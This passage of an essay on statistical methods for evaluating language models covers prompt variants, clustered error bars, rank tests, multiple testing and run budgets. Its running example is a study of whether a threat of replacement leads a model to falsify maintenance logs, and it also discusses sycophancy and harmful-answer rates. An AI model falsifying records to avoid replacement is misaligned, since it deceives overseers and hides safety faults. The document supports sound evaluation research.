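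The rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-7B had about a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 45% chance with the worst of the question's 25 rewordings.

Angell and colleagues also give a formula for the risk over many requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n independent requests exceeds τ is

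1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. Because the split was random, rewordings of the same request could appear on both sides. The test therefore shows the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it's weaker evidence that the method can do so for new kinds of request.

This growth with n is the main reason to report tails. A widely used model receives far more requests than any evaluation contains, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) argues that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to elicit the behaviour. The 99th percentile roughly indicates the worst to expect in 100 requests, and the 99.99th percentile the worst in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case about prompts that cause a model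 to consume excessive computing resources but are too rare to show up in an average. An attacker will also look for the worst variant and use it repeatedly, so the average over variants matters little for that threat.

There are also good arguments for reporting the mean. If the variants resemble actual use, the expected number of incidents depends only on the mean, whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few situations. The mean also uses data from every variant, while the worst case depends on only one. The worst case tends to get worse as variants are added, so a study with 1,000 variants will usually report a worse one than a study with 50, even if both test the same model.

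The choice should therefore depend on the purpose of the evaluation. To test whether the threat of replacement increases falsification, the researcher needs the mean difference and the share of templates in which the rate rises. One variant with a very high rate would be weak evidence, since adding an irrelevant sentence might produce a rate just as high. The mean is also suited to comparing two models on the same variants. A company deciding whether to let a model keep maintenance logs unsupervised should look at the upper quantiles and the worst variants, because a model with a low average rate may still conceal faults in one type of aircraft. Polo and colleagues' method can estimate quantiles without running every prompt on every question.

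When many variants are tested, the highest measured rate is usually above that variant's true rate because of luck. A researcher who reports a worst case should therefore rerun the worst few variants and publish the rates from the new runs, along with the number of variants searched.

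## Testing significance when each prompt is one observation

In the log study, the behaviour rate was 18% under the threat of replacement and 12% with the archive sentence. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. To find out how likely that is, the researcher needs the standard error of the difference, which depends on what counts as one observation. If the claim is about a kind of situation, each prompt is one observation, however many times the researcher runs it, because all of its runs test the same example of that situation.

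### Counting runs instead of prompts

Suppose the researcher runs ten variants 100 times each, and the model falsifies the log in 200 of the 1,000 runs. The average behaviour rate is 20%. If the 1,000 runs were independent observations, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be about 17.5% to 22.5%.

The runs aren't independent, because every run of a variant shares its wording. If the variants' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, some are near 10% and others near 30%. Ten new variants could easily include more of the high ones, and the interval doesn't account for this.

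The correct formula has a term for each source of chance. The measured rate of one variant has the same variance as in the calculation of d, σ_b² + w/n, which is the between-variant variance plus the noise from n runs. For yes-or-no results, w is the average of p(1 − p) over the variants, where p is a variant's true rate. Averaging over K independent variants divides this sum by K:

variance of the average rate = σ_b²/K + w/(Kn).

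In the example, σ_b² is 0.1², or 0.01, and w is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.01, or 0.15. The variance is 0.01/10 + 0.15/1,000 = 0.00115, so the standard error is 3.39 percentage points, 2.7 times the naive figure. The 95% interval is about 12% to 28%, with a multiplier of 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96 because ten rates give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Nearly all of the variance comes from the first term, which more runs can't reduce. With unlimited runs of the same ten variants, the standard error would fall only from 3.39 to 3.16 points. The researcher doesn't need to estimate the two terms separately, because the standard deviation of the ten measured rates, divided by √10, already includes both.

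Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score in the same way. He treats the questions as a sample from an unseen population and warns that pooling repeated answers to the same questions gives the wrong standard error. Treating grouped questions as independent causes a similar error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it changed the standard error by only about 10%.

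Some researchers try to remove the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise within questions into differences between them. In his example, a model's chances of answering different true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance rounds to 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Similarly, a model that falsifies the log in 20% of ordinary runs might never do so at temperature zero.

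### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Ball, Chen and Herley took the name "fixed-effect fallacy" from an old dispute in psychology. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised the statistics psychologists used in experiments with words and sentences. Their tests accounted for chance in the choice of people but treated the chosen words as if no others existed.

If an experimenter has 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and happens to pick slightly rarer verbs, nearly everyone will read the verbs more slowly. A test that allows only for differences between people will find a highly significant difference between nouns and verbs. Testing 400 people would make this false result look even more certain. In a prompt study, the runs correspond to the people and the prompts to the words.

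Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often different tests would report an effect that did not exist. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for random variation among only the people or only the words reported false effects at least ten times as often as they should. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% would then report an effect in at least half of the experiments where none existed.

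The problem persisted, and in 2012 Judd, Westfall and Kenny urged social psychologists to treat stimuli (the material they show to participants) as a random factor. They called the problem "pervasive but largely ignored" in their paper's subtitle. The title of a Psychological Statistics blog post about the paper, *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, adapts Clark's phrase.

Clark's critics thought that researchers had applied his argument too widely. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 1999) and a later paper, both summarised by Schuurman (2011), argue that the bias arises when the experimenter draws different items for each condition, and that careful matching greatly reduces it.

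Matching the templates in the log study makes the estimate more precise. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 20 points for the rates in each condition, but only 8 points for the differences within templates. With 100 templates, the standard error of the six-point difference is 8/√100, or 0.8 points, and the 95% interval is about 4.4 to 7.6. If the researcher ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the interval about 0.4 to 11.6. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" when two models answer the same questions. Matching cancels the differences in how tempting the templates are, but the effect of the threat still varies between templates. The researcher still has 100 observations, one per template.

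### Variants that are nearly copies

Even counting variants can exaggerate the amount of evidence if several of them come from the same scenario. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of observations from each source and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between sources. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. In the example of ten variants with 100 runs each, ρ is 0.01/0.16, or 0.0625, and the design effect is about 7.2. The 1,000 runs are therefore worth about 139 independent ones.

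Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this loss on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that a program makes by changing the names and numbers in templates. The score's standard deviation across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the score for the full pool of problems in 99% of the 100-template draws but only 51% of the ten-template draws. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the projects explained only about 3% of the variance, so concentrating the tasks in fewer projects did much less harm. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

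Bloom can produce this kind of set, such as 50 scenarios made up of five versions each of ten distinct ones. If the versions resemble one another as closely as Qiu's mathematics problems did (ρ = 0.74), the 50 carry about as much information as 13 independent scenarios. With the correlation he estimated for the software projects (0.037), they carry about as much as 44. The researcher can't know which correlation is closer to the true one without looking at the data. The safe course is to average the five versions of each scenario and treat the ten averages as the observations.

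### Error bars for small sets

Ten observations are too few for some of the usual methods. The standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true rates. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If the model falsifies the log in none of 20 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval implies that the model never falsifies it. The Wilson interval,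 which they recommend for independent yes-or-no results, has an upper limit of about 16% here.

Neither interval allows for groups. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of grouped questions, standard errors adjusted for the groups also gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the overall rate and the differences between groups together, contained the true rate as often as it should. Applied to the log, it would assume that each variant's rate θ_i comes from a common distribution:

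θ_i ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

Here θ is the overall rate, and a larger d means the variants' rates are closer together. An overall rate of 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points corresponds to a d of 15. The statistical model weights many combinations of θ and d by how well each fits the data, so uncertainty about the spread widens the interval for θ.

This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the distributions that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data from other distributions and found that the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the standard interval. It seems the better choice for a study with 10 or 20 variants.

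Google's *LearnLM* (2024) used hierarchical regressions for the same reason, because each of its experts rated every system several times. Alternatively, the software library *evalci* (2026) computes standard errors adjusted for groups and also handles paired comparisons. None of these calculations corrects the judge's mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against treating a model judge's raw scores as accurate, and its software offers a correction.

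### Ranking the target among the alternatives

The reference distribution allows a significance test that needs no standard error and no bell curve. The researcher measures the behaviour rate for the target sentence and for m irrelevant alternatives, and counts how many alternatives score at least as high as the target. If that number is b, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

If the threat is no different from the m irrelevant sentences, it is equally likely to rank in any of the m + 1 places when the researcher orders all the rates. If b of those sentences score at least as high as the threat, the p-value is the chance that the threat ranks in the top b + 1 places, which is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With m = 199 and b = 9, p is 10/200, or 0.05. The 1 in the numerator counts the threat itself. Without it, p would be zero whenever the threat scored higher than every alternative, and no finite number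 of comparisons could justify a p-value of zero.

The number of alternatives limits how small p can be. With 19, p cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05, however extreme the threat's rate is. With the 50 irrelevant sentences in the earlier design, the lowest possible value is about 0.02, and the threat is significant at the usual 0.05 level if at most one of the 50 has a rate at least as extreme.

The test assumes that the sentences are exchangeable, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the labels "threat" and "irrelevant" among them would not change the probability of any set of results. The rates can have any distribution, but the researcher must have treated all the sentences alike. A threat isn't exchangeable with the alternatives if it appears in more templates, if it has twice as many words, or if the researcher wrote it by hand and a generator wrote the rest.

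Choosing the threat by its result also breaks the assumption. If a researcher tries ten versions of the threat and submits the one with the highest rate, the test will still treat that version as a random draw. Even if threats have no effect, the best of ten has about a 40% chance of landing in the top 5% of the reference distribution.

### One sentence or a family of sentences

A rank test on one sentence shows whether that sentence is unusual. A claim about threats of replacement in general requires testing the average of a family of such sentences, which can give a different result.

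Suppose the 50 irrelevant sentences have an average rate of 12% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the ten versions of the threat average 18% with the same standard deviation. A typical version of the threat is one standard deviation above the irrelevant average, and about eight of the 50 irrelevant sentences would score at least as high, so that version's p-value is 9/51, or 0.18. The average of ten versions is much more precise than one result. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 6 × √(1/10 + 1/50), or about 2.1 points, so the six-point difference has a p-value of about 0.004.

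The researcher can also test the family without assuming that the data follow a bell curve. A program shuffles the labels among the 60 sentences thousands of times and calculates the difference between the averages after each shuffle. The p-value comes from the same formula, with the shuffles in place of the alternatives.

Both results are correct, because threats raise the rate on average but one threat is hard to distinguish from one irrelevant remark. When a paper rests on a single famous prompt, a critic of that prompt should use the rank test. A researcher who claims that models falsify logs to avoid replacement should test the family of threats, which requires several versions of the threat.

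### Why common paired tests fail

The size of a study with 100 templates can be misleading if it has only one version of each sentence, as Helm and Priebe (2026) show in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They studied generative surveys, in which a language model simulates many invented customers to test which of two messages appeals to them more. One customer was a 59-year-old professor with a high income. The model was given a remark such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and answered whether this customer would be interested in the product.

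To see how often standard tests give false positives, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the remark about sneakers into two halves and treated the halves as rival messages. Both halves advertise the same product, so a valid test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time.

They tried two common tests for paired data. The sign test counts how many customers lean towards each message. If the messages are equally attractive, each customer's leaning is like a coin toss, and 35 of 50 would be very unlikely to lean the same way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for how far each customer leans. Both tests assume that each customer's answers are independent of the others'.

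That assumption fails because all the customers read the same paraphrases. One paraphrase mentions "stylish sneakers", and another asks whether sneakers are available. If one half happens to contain more appealing wordings, most of the customers will lean towards it. With 50 customers, the sign test found a difference between the identical products in 31% to 72% of trials, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and runs, excluding the smallest of the ten models, which always answered "yes". In some larger simulated surveys, both tests gave false positives more than 80% of the time. Adding customers made the problem worse, just as adding readers does in Clark's case.

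Helm and Priebe's alternative treats the paraphrase as the observation. For each pair of paraphrases, one from each message, the researcher averages the difference over all customers. If the messages are equally attractive, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. A program randomly flips the signs of these averages many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions that produce an overall average at least as far from zero as the real one. On the same sneaker data with 50 customers, this test gave false positives in 2% to 8% of trials.

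The test needs at least six paraphrases to give a p-value below 0.05, and a realistic study needs more, although Helm and Priebe say it has exactly the right error rate with any number. Five paraphrases allow only 32 patterns of signs. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Helm and Priebe's trials with five paraphrases still produced some significant results, presumably because a p-value estimated from random sign flips can come out slightly too low.

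The paper's equations also give the two messages the same wording effects. These would cancel when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other, but in the experiment they didn't, because each half had its own paraphrases. In the log example, the templates are the same in both conditions, so their wording largely cancels. The inserted sentences differ, though, and if the study uses one threat and one archive sentence, any quirk of either sentence affects all 100 templates. A sign test over the templates could be highly significant because the archive sentence happens to be calming. The result would be sound for those two sentences but weak evidence about threats in general.

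A mixed model can handle templates and sentences together. It is a regression that includes both the effect under study and random differences between the items. For template i and sentence j, it could be

log-odds of falsification = β₀ + β₁T_j + a_i + b_iT_j + c_j,

where T_j is 1 for a threat and 0 for an irrelevant sentence. The number of interest is β₁, the average effect of a threat. The term a_i allows some templates to be more tempting than others, b_i allows the threat to work better in some of them, and c_j gives each sentence a quirk of its own. If the researcher leaves out c_j, the model will make the same mistake as the sign test. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistical tests in language research, therefore advises anyone who uses a Bayesian hierarchical model to state all of its parameters and justify the choices.

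### GSM-Symbolic re-examined

A well-known claim about language models shows how much the choice of significance test can matter. In the original GSM-Symbolic study, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from a popular school mathematics benchmark and made 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models generally scored lower on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that such models do not really reason.

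Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. They analysed each one with the mixed model

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁V + a_t,

where V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, and a_t is the difficulty of template t. This prevents 50 versions of the same question from counting as 50 independent questions. To get p-values, they refitted the model on 2,000 random redraws of the templates.

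Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. But with 20 tests at the 5% level, a false positive is likely even if there are no real drops, so Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. This guards against false positives as strictly as the ordinary Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real effects. Only phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still had a significant drop, from 60% to 40%. For Phi-3.5-mini, which fell by 7.6 points, the correction raised the p-value from 0.013 to 0.25.

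They then tested the eight models with four other prompt formats, in which the worked examples had a different style.

| Prompt format | Models tested | Significant drops before correction | Significant drops after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | Eight models | phi-2 |
| Simple rewording | 8 | phi-2, gemma-2b | gemma-2b |
| Rewording with headings for the known and unknown quantities | 8 | phi-2 | phi-2 |
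| Answer as a short program | 8 | Phi-3.5-mini | None |
| Answer as a program with the same headings | 8 | None | None |

No model had a significant drop under every format. Długosz and colleagues also noticed that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, which the original study had denied. When they added number size to the mixed model, the drops under the original prompt remained significant for only four of the eight models before correction, and again only for phi-2 after correction. Some of the apparent failure to reason may have been trouble with arithmetic, which would also explain why phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote programs and a computer ran them.

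These results undermine the claim that nearly every model has the weakness, but they don't show that most models lack it. Each model answered only 100 original questions, so a drop of five points is difficult to detect. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points. The 19 drops aren't independent evidence, though, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be easier than their new versions, every model's score will tend to fall, just as Helm and Priebe's customers tended to lean the same way. Długosz and colleagues fitted each model's results separately, but a single analysis that allowed for random differences between templates and between models would test the general claim better.

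In the table, Gemma-2-9b's drop was significant under the original format (7.9 points, p = 0.024) but not under the simple rewording (5.5 points, p = 0.11). The 2.4-point difference between these drops could easily be chance, so the results don't show that the rewording removed the problem. To claim that the format matters, a researcher has to test the difference between the two drops.

### Many tests and late decisions

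If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. A study that compares two prompt conditions on four models and five kinds of misbehaviour already has 20 tests. The correction for multiple testing should cover every test that the researcher could have presented as support for the claim, including those that the paper leaves out.

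Corrections for multiple tests are especially demanding for rank tests, because the number of alternatives limits how small p can be. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and a rank test needs at least 399 irrelevant alternatives to reach it. In CrowdStrike's data, if the rate for Tibet were higher than the rates for all of the roughly 30 configurations with no connection to Chinese politics, its p-value would be about 0.03. That would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had named this configuration in advance, but very weak evidence if it picked the worst of about 90 politically sensitive configurations after seeing the results.

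A researcher can also run many tests without noticing. After seeing the log results, they might decide that the judge's threshold was too strict, that templates at the floor should not count, or that the median suits the data better than the mean. Each choice may be reasonable, but three thresholds, two rules for the floor and two summaries allow 12 analyses, and the researcher will probably stop at one that gives a significant result. Using a large set of machine-written variants does not prevent this, and the size of the set may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

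When to stop adding variants is another such choice. If the researcher tests the data after each of five equal batches of variants and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a safer rule: continue sampling until the interval for the rate reaches a width fixed in advance. The interval can reach that width around any rate, so the researcher has much less opportunity to stop at a convenient result.

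The main remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the results. For the log, the plan would include the claim, the generator and its instructions, the rules for discarding variants, the irrelevant sentences, and the numbers of templates and runs. It would also include the judge, its threshold, the one comparison that decides the claim, and the test. The researcher can still explore the data, provided they label those results as exploratory in the paper.

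Preregistration is less convincing when the researcher has already tried similar prompts on the same model, which is easy to do and leaves no public trace. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah propose preregistering for the next language model, which avoids this problem because nobody outside the developer can have tuned a prompt on a model that is not yet available. A simpler safeguard is to explore with one set of variants, fix the analysis, and then have the generator write a fresh set for the final test. This only requires paying for more runs, whereas psychologists would have to recruit new participants.

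### Significant but trivial

With enough variants, almost any difference becomes significant, because two different sentences rarely have exactly the same effect. Suppose the threat raises the rate by half a point on average, and the differences within templates have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 100 templates, the standard error is 0.8 points, so a measured difference of half a point is not significant. With 1,600 templates, the standard error is 0.2 points, and the same difference has a p-value of about 0.01. The effect is the same size in both studies and is too small to matter in practice.

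To prevent this, the researcher can choose the smallest effect of interest before the study begins. For the log, that might be three points, perhaps because irrelevant sentences commonly move the rate by at least that much. The confidence interval then supports more useful conclusions than "significant" or "not significant".

| Templates | Measured difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
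| 100 | 6 points | 4.4 to 7.6 | An effect large enough to matter |
| 1,600 | 0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 | A real effect, too small to matter |
| 100 | 0.5 points | −1.1 to 2.1 | No effect large enough to matter |
| 10 | 0.5 points | −5.2 to 6.2 | Too little data to tell |

Most papers would report the last two rows as "not significant", although one study's results rule out an important effect and the other's are almost uninformative. An equivalence test formally distinguishes these cases. It tests separately whether the effect is below three points and whether it is above minus three. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that any effect is smaller than three points in either direction. Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3 gives the same answer. The 90% intervals are slightly narrower than those in the table but lead to the same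 conclusions.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) describe a Bayesian version in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, which compares two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) over many datasets. Their method gives the probability that the two are practically equivalent, and analysing the datasets together makes each dataset's estimate more accurate. A similar model with templates in place of datasets could give the probability that the threat changes the rate by less than three points.

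Equivalence tests matter most when a developer claims that a model is safe. A developer that ran ten templates and found no significant effect of the threat might report that its model doesn't falsify logs to avoid replacement. But the interval in the last row of the table includes an effect of six points, as large as the one that started the investigation.

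## What the method costs in runs, money and attention

A developer that has tested only ten templates can narrow its interval by paying for more runs, but how much the interval narrows depends on how the developer splits those runs between new variants and repeats. The runs may be the cheapest part of the study, because someone also has to check the variants, verify the judge and read at least some of the responses.

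### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose the researcher can afford 1,000 runs of the maintenance log scenario. As before, the average behaviour rate is 20% and the variants' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance formula for the average rate gives these standard errors.

| Variants | Runs per variant | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.39 |
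| 50 | 20 | 1.87 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.26 |

For a fixed total number of runs, using more variants always helps, though most of the gain comes from the first ones added. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, showing that one response per prompt is best as long as extra independent prompts are available and cost nothing.

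Benchmark studies have found the same thing in practice. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the budget on new questions first and then on new prompt wordings. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw a new format and new worked examples for every question instead of fixing them for the whole benchmark. They report similar robustness with less than half the computation of earlier methods.

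But variants do cost something, especially if people check them. If c_v is the cost of writing and checking one variant and c_r is the cost of one run with its judgement, the number of runs per variant that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

n = √[(c_v/c_r) × (w/σ_b²)].

In the example, w/σ_b² is 0.15/0.01, or 15. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgement and a cent or less for a model's. If checking a variant also costs $5, and a run with its judgement costs five cents, the best number of runs per variant is about 39. With $1,000, a researcher could pay for 198 variants with one run each, giving a standard error of 2.8 points, or 142 variants with 40 runs each, giving about 1 point. One run per variant is therefore a good rule only if the researcher doesn't check each variant.

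Researchers also need repeated runs to identify unusual variants. If all 200 variants had a true rate of 20%, about 12 would still show three or more falsified logs in five runs, and the researcher might mistake them for dangerous wordings. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes when the budget is small. It suggests choosing prompts by the lower end of their confidence intervals, which favours those whose high scores are well established.

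Safety tests that only need a verdict for each prompt seem to require fewer repeats. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority verdict from three responses matched it 95% of the time. But under a majority verdict, a model counts as safe on a prompt even if eight of its 20 responses are harmful.

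Repeats can help the overall estimate too when they agree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to limit how wrong the estimate could be. On programming problems, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method's intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The log study would probably gain less, because a model that falsifies the log in 20% of runs often gives different results across runs of the same variant.

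### Where the variation comes from

The best number of runs depends heavily on w/σ_b², which differs between outcomes even within a single experiment. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each model, for 12,000 responses. Software scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 and measured fluency by counting the ideas.

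| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |
| Prompts that work differently on different models | 12.07% | About 11% |

The models were more original mainly when the prompt asked them to be, so the 36.43% is not a good measure of prompt sensitivity. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model it was the most creative person or warning it against generic ideas, and three of these raised originality. Four other prompts made only small changes, such as rewording the request or adding typing errors, and scored about the same as the original. None of the prompts asked for more ideas, which probably explains why they had so little effect on fluency.

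In a study of one model, the choice of model adds no variance. Prompts then account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in fluency, compared with 6% in the log example, where a single yes-or-no result is very noisy. At the prices above, the best number of runs per variant would be about 5 for originality, 15 for fluency and 39 for the log. A researcher can't know in advance which case is closest, and results about plastic bottles are a poor guide to results about deception. Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate the sources of variance before choosing a design. For the log, a pilot of 20 variants with ten runs each would give a rough estimate.

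### Getting more from fewer runs

A researcher who wants the whole distribution over variants does not have to run every combination. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues published in 2024, fills in the missing results with a statistical model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers question j correctly under prompt template i is

1/[1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))],

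where θ_i is how helpful the template is and β_j is how difficult the question is. The method samples pairs so that every template and every question appears about equally often, estimates the two sets of numbers, and uses them to predict the rest. More elaborate versions also use the text of the templates, so that similar templates inform one another's estimates.

On MMLU, this gave the distribution over 100 templates for one to four times the cost of testing one. Polo and colleagues could estimate the median accurately from as few as 200 answers, but the extreme percentiles needed more. They also tried 100 templates for a judge's instructions, and the ranking of four models changed in 36% of them, so a study should vary the judge's prompt too.

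The savings would be useful for a log study that combines 100 templates with 60 inserted sentences, since a full grid would have 6,000 cells. But the simple formula assumes that a template is equally tempting, on this scale, whatever sentence it contains. If one threat works only in hospital scenarios, the method will tend to average out that exception. It also requires a fixed pool of prompts, so it doesn't help the researcher decide which variants to include.

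ReliableEval, by Lior and colleagues, estimates how many prompt variants an evaluation needs. The researcher runs a reference model on many resamplings of the benchmark, each with a new random choice of wording and format, and treats the average score as the true score. The paper uses 100 resamplings. A program then draws many smaller sets from these and finds the smallest set size at which the average rarely differs from the full result by more than a chosen margin. Lior and colleagues suggest a margin of one percentage point and a 90% chance of staying within it.

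The researchers applied the method to five models and three tests: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives each average score and, in brackets, its standard deviation over resamplings, calculated from the published variances.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% (3.0) | 47% (1.7) | 85% (under 0.7) | $100 |
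| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (3.2) | 27% (1.0) | 79% (1.4) | $420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% (7.1) | 37% (1.4) | 75% (5.6) | $60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% (2.0) | 37% (7.0) | 86% (under 0.7) | $60 |
| Grok-3 | 47% (1.7) | 43% (1.4) | 86% (1.0) | $60 |

Lior and colleagues found that the number of resamplings needed depends on both the model and the test. By a rough calculation from the standard deviations, a one-point margin on GPQA Diamond takes about 11 resamplings for Claude, 27 for Llama and nearly 140 for DeepSeek. Setting the number from Llama's results would therefore give DeepSeek far too few. Within a family, a smaller, cheaper model can be used to set the number, since Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit on the resamplings needed for Llama-3.3-70B.

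Some of the spread on SimpleQA comes from the choice of questions rather than prompt wording, because each resampling also drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. That alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.4 points, close to the figure for four of the five models. Only Claude's standard deviation, 7.0 points, is clearly too large to explain this way.

The suggested margin of 0.01 doesn't suit behavioural studies well. Each resampling of GPQA Diamond averages 198 questions, while one run of a log variant gives a single yes or no. With one run per variant and a true rate of 20%, a one-point margin would take about 4,300 variants and a three-point margin about 480. Lior and colleagues apply the same margin to the variance, where it is much too loose. The largest variance in their results is 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin. A researcher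 who wants to know how much the variants differ needs a separate, stricter margin for the spread.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, follows the ReliableEval approach and uses up to ten versions of each of its 222 questions. This makes 2,131 prompts per model and 36,227 responses across all models. Two language models scored each response, producing more than 72,000 scores.

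### An alignment study for $80

A small project from July 2026 gives an idea of what alignment research can be done with little money. The team, who were new to evaluation work, studied whether rewording a prompt changes a model's honesty, its willingness to persuade people of harmful things, or its sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, with changes ranging from typing errors and formatting to tone and framing. The team tested 14 models and used language models as judges.

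The final set of runs cost about $80. The work took about 100 hours, even though a language model did much of the coding and analysis. At $20 an hour, the labour would have cost $2,000, or 25 times as much as the runs.

To keep the cost down, the team used two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. It ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. If the team applied every variation to every base prompt, it collected about 12,000 responses at less than a cent each.

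An effect found in one model or evaluation usually did not appear in another. The data did not show that larger models were less affected by rewording, or that deeper changes such as tone mattered more than typing errors, though the team had expected both. On sycophancy, nearly all the models changed more between variations of a prompt than between repeats of the same prompt, but this was less clear for the other two behaviours.

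One consistent effect was that presenting the request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, especially less capable ones. The team acknowledged that the link with capability came largely from a few weak Llama models, and that it had picked this combination out of many after seeing the data. A hypothetical framing may also change the meaning of the request, because flattering someone about an imagined plan has fewer consequences than flattering them about a real one.

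The design was very unlikely to produce clear results for individual models. On the honesty evaluation, a single variation had only eight runs per model, four for each of two base prompts, while the original wording had 40. If the true rate is near 50%, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. An effect would need to be close to 40 points to stand out from noise, even before correcting for the 26 variations and 14 models. The inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that wording has unpredictable effects, because noise alone would produce similar results.

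The team admitted that having so few base prompts made it hard to generalise, and that many scores were near zero or one, which left them little room to change. It also called its choice of variations too limited and arbitrary, and said it still had to examine, among other things, the quality of the machine-written variations and of the judges' verdicts. Using more base prompts with fewer repeats of each would have helped the team generalise without adding runs, but someone would have had to write and check the extra prompts, and labour was already the larger expense.

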